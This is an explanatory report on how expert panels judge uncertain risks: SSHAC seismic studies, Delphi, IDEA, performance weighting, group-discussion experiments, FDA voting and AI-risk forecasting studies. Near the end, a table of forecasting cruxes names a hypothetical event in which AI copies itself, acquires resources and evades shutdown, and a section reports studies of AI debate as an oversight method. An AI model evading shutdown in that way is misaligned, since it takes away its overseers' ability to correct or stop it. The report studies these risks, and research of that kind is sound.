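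Accounts differ on how much of the gap these faults explain. The National Research Council reported that correcting for how Livermore had questioned its experts reduced the gap to small factors, which it regarded as satisfactory agreement. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that Livermore's means stayed systematically higher even after a revision in 1993, at the annual probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million that usually matter most for a plant's safety. Budnitz and colleagues found no completely satisfactory explanation. Much, but probably not all, of the disagreement between the studies therefore came from how the teams questioned experts and combined their answers.

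### How a SSHAC study works

In 1993 the commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Some of those involved wanted it to decide which study was right, but its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, instead designed a procedure for future studies.

A SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of defensible interpretations, rather than to find the one correct model. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. In 1997 the committee defined these as the views that the wider technical community would hold if its members had taken part in the study. Some readers took this as an instruction to poll the profession, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reworded it in 2012 to refer to "technically defensible interpretations".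 Under the new wording, a model with poor support in the data should get little weight, however many scientists favour it.

The study team records its disagreements in a logic tree, whose branches are possible models, each with a weight. Suppose the team gives a weight of 70% to one model of a fault and 30% to a model in which the fault is more active. It also gives 60% to one model of ground motion and 40% to another that triples the hazard. The four combinations might put the annual chance of dangerous shaking at 1, 3, 5 and 15 in 100,000, with a weighted mean of about 4 in 100,000. The combination with the highest hazard has a weight of only 12% but supplies 45% of that mean, so an engineer who sees the whole tree knows which assumption most needs further research.

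Experts in a SSHAC study have defined roles. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. A resource expert explains a dataset or method. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including any of her own, and an integrator turns the results into a distribution and takes responsibility for it. One person may play several roles at different times, but everyone must know which role she is playing. Peer reviewers follow the work throughout, so they can object before the team fixes its models.

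Budnitz and colleagues set out four levels of study.

| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How other experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator | Mainly through their published work |
| 2 | An integrator | The integrator also contacts them individually |
| 3 | An integrator, usually with a team | They debate their positions together in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, whose judgements a facilitator-integrator combines | They debate in workshops, and each evaluator also gives her own assessment |

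The choice of study level depends on how complex and contentious a question is, how much it affects the hazard and how much money is available. The committee gives the example of a bridge in southern Illinois, where an integrator could review earlier studies of the region if the bridge were an ordinary one. If it were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest and federal funding depended on understanding the region's prehistoric earthquakes, the sponsor might pay for a Level 3 study of that question and use Level 1 for everything else. In practice, costs rise most sharply between Levels 2 and 3 because workshops begin at Level 3.

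Studies at Levels 3 and 4 need at least three workshops. In the first, the participants identify the questions that matter most to the hazard and the data that bear on them. In the second, proponents present rival interpretations and challenge one another. The evaluators then build preliminary models, and analysts calculate the hazard these imply. In the third, the evaluators see which of their assumptions most affect the result and defend or revise them. They then complete the models, and the analysts run the final calculations.

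The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises against showing experts the absolute level of hazard while they are still evaluating the evidence, because they might adjust their judgements to reach a figure they expect. It also recommends that regulators attend the workshops as observers and comment at set times. The peer reviewers report in writing after each workshop. The Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) also requires them to send the sponsor a closure letter at the end.

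Some disagreements in workshops turn out to be misunderstandings. In an earlier study of the Peach Bottom reactor in Pennsylvania, experts gave probabilities for the pressure at which the containment building would fail. Each reviewer had interpreted the question somewhat differently. A probability of 20% for a given pressure could mean a 20% chance that it was the one true failure pressure, or that a fifth of such failures would happen at that pressure. The committee's own workshops on ground motion separated such misunderstandings from scientific disagreements, and afterward one participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees."

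Those experts still disagreed about which single model they would use, but when the committee asked them to spread weights over all the models, their answers were very similar. Budnitz and colleagues concluded that a panel that cannot agree on the science can often still agree on how to represent the field's disagreement. At Level 4, they therefore ask each expert first for her own assessment and then for what she thinks the whole community's assessment is.

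If the panel's assessments still differ, the facilitator-integrator normally weights them equally. The committee allowed exceptions for an expert who will not consider any model but her own. On a panel of five, equal weights would give her model 20%. If four more experts joined and none supported it, its weight would drop to 11%, so 20% may overstate its support in the field. This justifies a lower weight only if the other four panelists are typical of the field, and it doesn't show whether the dissenter is right. The committee saw no reason to reduce her weight if that would barely change the final hazard.

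### Criticism and contested results

A National Research Council panel reviewed the procedure while the committee was writing it. In its *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation* (1995), the panel agreed that discussion was a better way to combine views than a mechanical formula. But it feared that the facilitator-integrator could become a "super expert" who overruled the others, and it warned against presenting a consensus where none existed. It also found a contradiction between the committee's aim that independent teams reach comparable results and its reliance on a powerful facilitator whose required qualifications it had not clearly stated.

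The panel's final review favoured the idea of a facilitator-integrator and the two ground-motion workshops. However, the National Research Council judged the highest level of study so costly that sponsors would almost certainly use it only for major critical facilities. It considered some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted, and it was not sure that experts could assess what their whole community believed. It suggested that a judgement might be at least as valid as a quantitative rule for the hardest problem, combining a group's opinions.

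The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that no quantitative test can establish whether a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from the process and the peer reviewers' endorsement. These can show that a team considered an interpretation, but they cannot prove that the team gave it the right weight.

A dispute of this kind arose at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. After the Fukushima disaster, the commission asked US plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and Pacific Gas & Electric, the plant's owner, completed a Level 3 study of local earthquake sources in 2015. In 2024 three campaign groups, including San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the commission to shut the plant. The geophysicist Peter Bird argued on their behalf that the company had given too little weight to thrust faults under the site, where one block of rock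 is pushed up over another. He put the yearly chance that an earthquake would damage the reactor core at about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly 50 times the company's figure of about 3 in 100,000. The company's critics could also point out that it had commissioned and paid for the study itself.

PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Switzerland's nuclear sites, produced higher hazard estimates than earlier work. In 2005 an industry critic, Gösgen plant engineer Jens-Uwe Klügel, argued that the SSHAC procedure had exaggerated the uncertainty and therefore the hazard. A wider range of models does tend to raise the mean hazard estimate, as the earlier examples show, so an owner and a campaigner who accept the same best estimate may still disagree about how much uncertainty to include.

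### Delphi and IDEA

SSHAC experts argue face to face, which can help a group find errors but may also let a senior or forceful member sway the rest. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed an alternative called Delphi in the 1950s and 1960s. It has four main steps:

1. A facilitator sends the same questions to each expert, who answers privately.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, often with anonymous reasons.
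3. The experts revise their answers privately, and the facilitator repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.
4. The facilitator reports the median or mean of the last round.

If the overseers who said 1%, 5% and 30% used Delphi, the two with the lower estimates might read that an attacker could combine several small weaknesses in the safeguards, and raise them without knowing who had made the point. Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds, although they can't as easily question the person who knows most.

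In 1999, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individuals' estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists judging a rare failure. Experts may also move towards the median they have just seen, so narrowing estimates do not prove that a Delphi panel is improving.

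The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines private estimates with open discussion. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The facilitator then shows the group everyone's figures without names. The experts discuss the evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, but they do not have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking the mean. Asking for the limits before the best estimate is meant to stop experts from fixing on one number and giving a narrow range around it.

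Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. The pooled group estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved them further. These results are direct evidence of accuracy on real forecasts, but the forecasts were all about measurable events that resolved soon.

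### Weighting experts by their record

Both protocols usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These "seed questions" concern quantities in the experts' field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each seed question and each question of real interest, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

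If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest values, 45% between the lowest and middle ones, 45% between the middle and highest ones, and 5% above the highest. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares, *s*ᵢ the shares actually observed, and *N* the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

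| True answers in each of the four intervals, out of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The expert in the last row expected two answers to fall outside her outer limits, but ten did. The analyst also scores how informative each expert is, because someone could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, and is zero if her calibration is below a cutoff. The analyst often chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so a badly overconfident expert usually loses nearly all her influence.

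Performance weights could change whether release is allowed. If the overseers who said 1%, 5% and 30% earned weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, their weighted mean would be 5.1%, and release could go ahead. If those weights were reversed, the mean would be 19.6%, well above the limit.

The main dispute is whether the weights still work on questions the analyst did not use to set them. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights set on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, too narrow a margin to rule out luck. Cooke objected that this test was biased against his method. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on 33 studies. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the remaining 20%. On a combined measure of calibration and information, performance weights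 beat equal weights in 26 of the 33.

However, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on the held-out questions than the equally weighted ones. They scored better overall because they were much more informative, giving narrower ranges. An overseer who fears underestimating a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges, since the combined measure does not account for how harmful each kind of error would be.

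Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that the case for unequal weights was weak, partly because seed questions may not measure the expertise that the real question requires. In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi replied with data on about 530 experts. They shuffled the experts at random between panels and found that chance could not explain how much experts on the same panel differed in performance. This is good evidence that some experts are reliably better at seed questions, but it does not show that they are also better at judging events with no track record. Forecasting tournaments on AI risk face the same difficulty. Cooke co-wrote the two largest favourable analyses, so an independent replication would be valuable.

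Performance weights may also be hard to defend in public. If an overseer's weight falls to zero, her judgment no longer counts towards the estimate because of a test on other questions, and the people she represents may not accept that. Budnitz and colleagues favoured equal weights partly because a study team using them doesn't have to argue before a regulator about who is the best expert.

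## Does discussion make a group's judgement more accurate?

Most committees read the same file, discuss it and vote, and few give more weight to members who score better on test questions. Experiments on whether discussion improves accuracy have given conflicting results, partly because researchers define discussion differently. In some studies people see each other's estimates but give no reasons, and in others they argue until they agree.

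### Seeing other people's figures

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They estimated each answer five times and earned money for close estimates. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

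Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of the group's range than the middle. Even so, the students' confidence rose more on these questions than on those where they saw no one else's estimates.

A group can converge without its mean estimate becoming more accurate. If error is measured as squared distance from the truth, the error of the group's mean equals the members' average error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 6, 10 and 17, then each moves halfway towards the mean of 11. Their average error and the variance fall by the same amount, so the mean is still 11 and its error is unchanged.

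| | Estimates | Mean | Error of the mean | Members' average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6, 10, 17 | 11 | 1 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| After | 8.5, 10.5, 14 | 11 | 1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

The mean is no better, but the members are individually much closer to the truth. Individual students in Zurich must also have moved closer to the truth on average, because the spread fell while the collective error hardly changed, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified. The greater danger is that an outsider, such as a minister reading the group's report, may take the narrow range as evidence that the answer is well established.

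Seeing other people's estimates can also improve the accuracy of the group's mean. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran an online experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the estimates of the same number of other members. In others, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. Becker (2018) reports in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that estimates became more accurate in the groups with equal connections, while groups with a central person were as likely to get worse as to improve.

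The equal groups improved because the more accurate members changed their estimates less, so the mean moved towards their estimates. Discussion helps in this way only if the stubborn members are also better informed.

### What changes when people can talk

In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) compared discussion with exchanging numerical estimates. They randomly assigned 4,000 people to 200 groups of 20 and gave each group one factual question. Half the groups talked in a chatroom for three minutes, and the other half spent the same time revising their estimates after seeing everyone else's. The mean estimate became more accurate in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged estimates, and neither figure differs reliably from 50%. In three earlier experiments, including the Zurich one, exchanging estimates had improved the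 mean in 61% of cases.

The pattern was clearer when the researchers sorted the chat groups by their starting estimates. Discussion improved the group's mean 69% of the time when most members began on the same side of that mean as the true answer, but only 40% of the time when most began on the other side. In the groups that exchanged numbers, the side on which most members began made little difference.

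The explanation is that a conversation can give one person far more influence than the rest. In a simplified model, the group's estimate after discussion is

*C* × *H* + (1 − *C*) × *L*,

where *H* is the dominant member's estimate, *L* is the average of everyone else's and *C* is the dominant member's share of the influence. Take the three overseers who said 1%, 5% and 30%, whose mean was 12%, and suppose the true risk is 20%. If the member who said 30% dominates with half the influence, the group's estimate rises to 16.5%, which is closer to the truth. If the member who said 1% dominates, it falls to 9.25%, below their organisation's 10% limit, and release would go ahead.

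Only one of the three overseers began above the mean, so if influence is unrelated to accuracy, discussion has a one-in-three chance of helping them. If the true risk were 5%, the chance would be two in three. Free discussion is therefore least reliable when a minority has correctly seen a danger that the rest have missed. A committee can't use this pattern to decide whether to talk, because it would have to know whether the true risk is above or below its mean.

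Groups were significantly more likely to improve if their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the true answer, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. All the participants were anonymous strangers, so the experiment left out rank and reputation, which may give one member of a real committee even more influence.

### Facts that only one member knows

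Discussion should help most when members know different things. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile", in which members can identify the best option only by combining what each knows privately. Suppose three people must choose between two reactor designs. Design A has six advantages and design B has four. Everyone knows all of B's advantages, but A's are split among them, two to each person. Each person therefore starts out preferring B, although together they know enough to see that A is better.

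In 2012 Li Lu, Y. Connie Yuan and Poppy Lauretta McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew, by two standard deviations. Groups that brought up more of their private information made better decisions. Whether groups met online or in person made no difference.

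Shared facts are more likely to come up by chance alone. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact they all know comes up 66% of the time and a private one 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile members' initial preferences favour the wrong one. A chair who starts by asking for everyone's verdict makes this worse. She would do better to ask first what each member has seen that the others may not have, and leave the verdicts until later. The same approach could have let the two inspectors who each knew about one component settle whether the safeguard would fail.

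Groups do very well when one member can prove her answer to the others. In a standard logic puzzle, people see four cards and must pick which to turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Most choose the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups. Once one person explains why the odd number matters, the others can check the reasoning.

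A risk estimate seldom comes with a proof, so listeners may rely on how confident the speaker sounds. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested an anonymous procedure similar to Delphi and found that a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to give a confident wrong answer. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted to being undecided. A committee can separate questions whose answers a member can demonstrate from those whose answers no one can. For example, a member can use the records to show the others whether a test used the production version of a model, but not how likely an attacker is to defeat the model next year.

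### One panel or several

Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of discussion on experts who review grant proposals. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both assessed the same 65 medical research proposals. They measured agreement between the panels on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, the panels' agreement was 0.23, the same as when the researchers averaged the scores that reviewers had given separately beforehand.

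In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues convened four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and gave them the same pool of applications. Discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but moved the panels further apart. If two panels give the same proposal very different scores, at least one of them has misjudged it, and agreement within each panel does not reveal the error. Agreement between panels would not prove accuracy either, since two panels can share a mistake.

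Discussion can still be valuable if an organisation combines the judgements of several panels. In 2018 Joaquín Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment with a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered general-knowledge questions alone, including how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, which had a minute to agree on an answer to each question. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers.

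The groups in Buenos Aires did not influence one another, so errors that arose in their discussions could cancel out when their estimates were averaged. If four panels each typically miss by eight percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically miss by about four. Most regulators convene only one panel, so they don't get this benefit. Becker notes that Navajas and colleagues did not compare discussion with an exchange of written estimates, although participants reported that giving explicit arguments was an important part of their conversations.

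The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, is closer to the work of overseers because its volunteers forecast real political and economic events. It competed from 2011 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in online teams, then scored their probabilities once the outcomes were known. In their book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

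Team members shared news and questioned each other's reasoning, but each entered a separate forecast and nobody had to agree. They worked together for months and saw their scores as events resolved. The result is strong evidence for that combination, but weaker evidence about a committee that meets for one day and never learns whether it was right. It also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of the extra research teammates did for one another.

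### People judging debates between AI systems

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested discussion and voting in a setting built for AI oversight. It used debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge picks one. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The study analysed responses from 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their subject.

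Among 92 people who judged alone, reading a debate raised the share choosing the true statement from 41% to 58%. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser became much more confident but no more accurate.

Another 127 people read a debate, recorded an answer and then joined a chatroom. Each room held two to four participants and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the session after three to ten minutes. Participants did not have to reach agreement. Before the chat, 63.0% had the right answer, and afterwards 62.2% did. Seven people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale.

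Independent voting seems to have done better, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Carro and colleagues later assembled 72 groups of three from participants who had read the same debate, and counted as votes the answers they had already given. The majority in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Both figures use majority voting, so the rise measures the effect of reading the debate, not of voting. Individuals reached almost the same accuracy, 62.2%, after deliberation.

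Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final share of correct groups to 65.3%, or two more groups out of 72. In a larger pool of participants, those who reported confidence of at least 75 after reading the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. A committee that wants to use members' confidence should probably record it before they talk, since talking raised confidence without improving accuracy.

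The researchers tried forced consensus only on panels of AI models. They used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to start from a true general belief and some from a false one. When the copies had to agree, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 44%. The drop came from panels in which two of the three had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. A copy in the minority after the debate changed its answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it didn't.

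In panels of seven AI judges drawn from five different models, free deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the study doesn't show which kind of variety helped. Carro and colleagues call all these group results preliminary. The judges assessed simple factual statements that no outside expert had checked, and their errors came largely from beliefs the researchers had given them. People under pressure to agree may behave differently.

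### How the FDA's committees vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In many of these meetings, members used to vote one after another. In 2008 the FDA recommended that they all vote at once, because earlier votes might influence later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. The committee still discusses the question in public first. Members then vote by raising their hands, marking ballots or pressing buttons, and afterwards each states her vote and her reasons for the record.

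A simple model shows how voting in turn could make a group less accurate. Suppose 13 members have each formed a private view that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If they all vote at the same time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each sensibly treats the earlier votes as evidence. If the first two vote yes, a third who privately favours no will see two views against her one and also vote yes. The fourth member learns nothing from that vote, so she faces the same choice, and so does everyone after her. A vote of 13 to 0 may therefore reflect only two members' private views, and the majority is right only 84% of the time.

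Real FDA members have already heard one another speak for hours before they vote, so they learn less from one another's votes, and voting simultaneously cannot undo the influence of a forceful speaker earlier in the day. Simultaneous voting may matter most to a member who has stayed quiet and would rather not be the only one to vote no.

The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord examined votes from the sequential period to see whether members copied earlier voters. Later voters may agree with earlier ones simply because they have read the same trial data, so the researchers built a statistical model to separate the effect of shared evidence from that of copying. They concluded that some members had gone along with earlier votes against their own judgement. This finding supports the agency's reason for the change, but it depends on the model's assumptions about what members privately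 thought.

It is harder to establish whether the new method produces better advice. The FDA's decisions can't be used to check the advice, because the agency sees the vote before it decides. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and that in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. The committees may have been too lenient, or the agency too cautious. Later safety data could show which was right in some cases, but mostly for drugs that reached the market.

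### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it knew more about a subject. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite the respondents to a meeting, usually over a weekend. The participants receive a briefing that sets out the main arguments, discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who hold opposing views. They then answer the survey again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, which removes one source of pressure to conform.

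Participants' opinions often change considerably. In a 1994 British poll on crime with about 300 participants, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. In eight polls that Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998 to help plan their supply, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from an average of 52% to 84%. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell (2002) found that participants in the British poll also answered more factual questions correctly after the meeting.

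Neither result measures accuracy. The factual questions test what participants have learned about the subject, but a person can learn a great deal about electricity prices and still misjudge how much a new plant will cost. A change of opinion may bring people closer to the truth or take them further from it, and a question such as how much to pay for cleaner power may have no correct answer. A briefing that left out the best argument on one side could also raise test scores and shift opinions. Fishkin's method guards against this by having advocates of different positions review the materials, but the survey results alone would not show whether that review had failed.

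The method is better suited to value disagreements, because it shows which outcomes people care about after they have heard the trade-offs. South Korea used a version of it in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among the 471 citizens who took part, support for finishing them rose from 37% to 60% and opposition rose from 28% to 41%, because more than a third had begun undecided. The government resumed construction. But 53% of the same citizens wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power in the long run, so many of those who supported finishing the two reactors also wanted less nuclear power eventually.

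## What happens when committed opponents are asked to find the source of their disagreement?

Overseers may have argued for one side for years, whereas citizens in a deliberative poll seldom have a public position to defend, and many arrive undecided. Adversarial collaboration and double crux are two procedures in which committed opponents look for the question that divides them instead of debating their conclusions.

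### How the procedures work

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed it as an alternative to trading hostile papers. In 2001 he published a protocol with Barbara Mellers and his opponent Ralph Hertwig. Its main steps are:

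1. The opponents agree on a neutral arbiter.
2. They design a study together. Each names results that would change her mind at least somewhat, and says how she would interpret results she does not expect.
3. The arbiter records these statements, so that nobody can revise them later.
4. Once the results are in, each side may propose a further experiment, because people who dislike a result usually think of new objections to it.
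5. They publish jointly and state where they still disagree.

Asking committed opponents to find the source of their disagreement can work very well. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had contradictory results on whether people try harder to reach goals they helped to set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they compared their methods and ran joint experiments. Much of the conflict arose because Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for an assigned goal, while Erez's had only told them what it was. Kahneman reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. The two reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as facilitator, and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth or so of people.

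Double crux is a conversation technique developed by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning. Two people first restate their disagreement as a precise claim. Each then lists the beliefs behind their view and asks which of them, if false, would change their mind. They compare lists, looking for a statement they disagree about that would lead either of them to change their mind about the original claim if they changed their mind about the statement. If they find one, they argue about that instead, and repeat the process if this new disagreement rests on another.

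The security lead's crux was whether the safeguards would survive a determined attacker. If the engineer would also change her vote over that question, it is a double crux. But if the engineer's vote depends on what a rival company will do, the two have separate cruxes, and each could win the argument over her own crux without changing the other's vote. The evidence that double crux works comes mostly from people who teach and practise it.

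### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-term questions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with members of their own group, and then joined teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, they saw another team's forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. They could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting how others would answer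 them.

AI experts and superforecasters ended far apart on the risk from AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe, whether or not it led to extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Critics, including some participants, said this was because discussion had tailed off as the months passed and few of the experts could make the strongest case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore designed a smaller, more intensive study.

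### Eight weeks with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the new study, which ran in April and May 2023. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Most of these were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

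Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics read material on the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

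| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Little of this change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Only two of the six gave reasons related to the substance of the debate, such as better evidence on how often humans had driven related species extinct.

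### What makes a good crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk in 2100 if it happened. The researchers calculated how high each person would have to put the risk if it didn't happen.

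They then measured the "value of information", or how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the possible crux. The value of information is

P(*C*) × *D*(P(*U*|*C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *D*(P(*U*|not *C*), P(*U*)),

where *D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures how far a probability has moved from *p* to *q*.

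In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, *D* is 0.0080 for the first change and 0.0027 for the second. Weighted by 35% and 65%, they add up to 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux provides about 2% of that value, which makes it a good crux by the standards of this study.

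A dramatic event scores low on the measure if the forecaster thinks it very unlikely, and any event scores zero if it would leave her estimate unchanged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's data, for example, one sceptic put the risk at 3% whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and an attack hurt at least a hundred people.

### The cruxes they found

The table shows the median answers on five of the questions.

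| Event by about 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
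| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Compulsory testing and faster US economic growth are familiar subjects of debate, but they turned out to be poor cruxes. Neither would change the view of the median member of either group.

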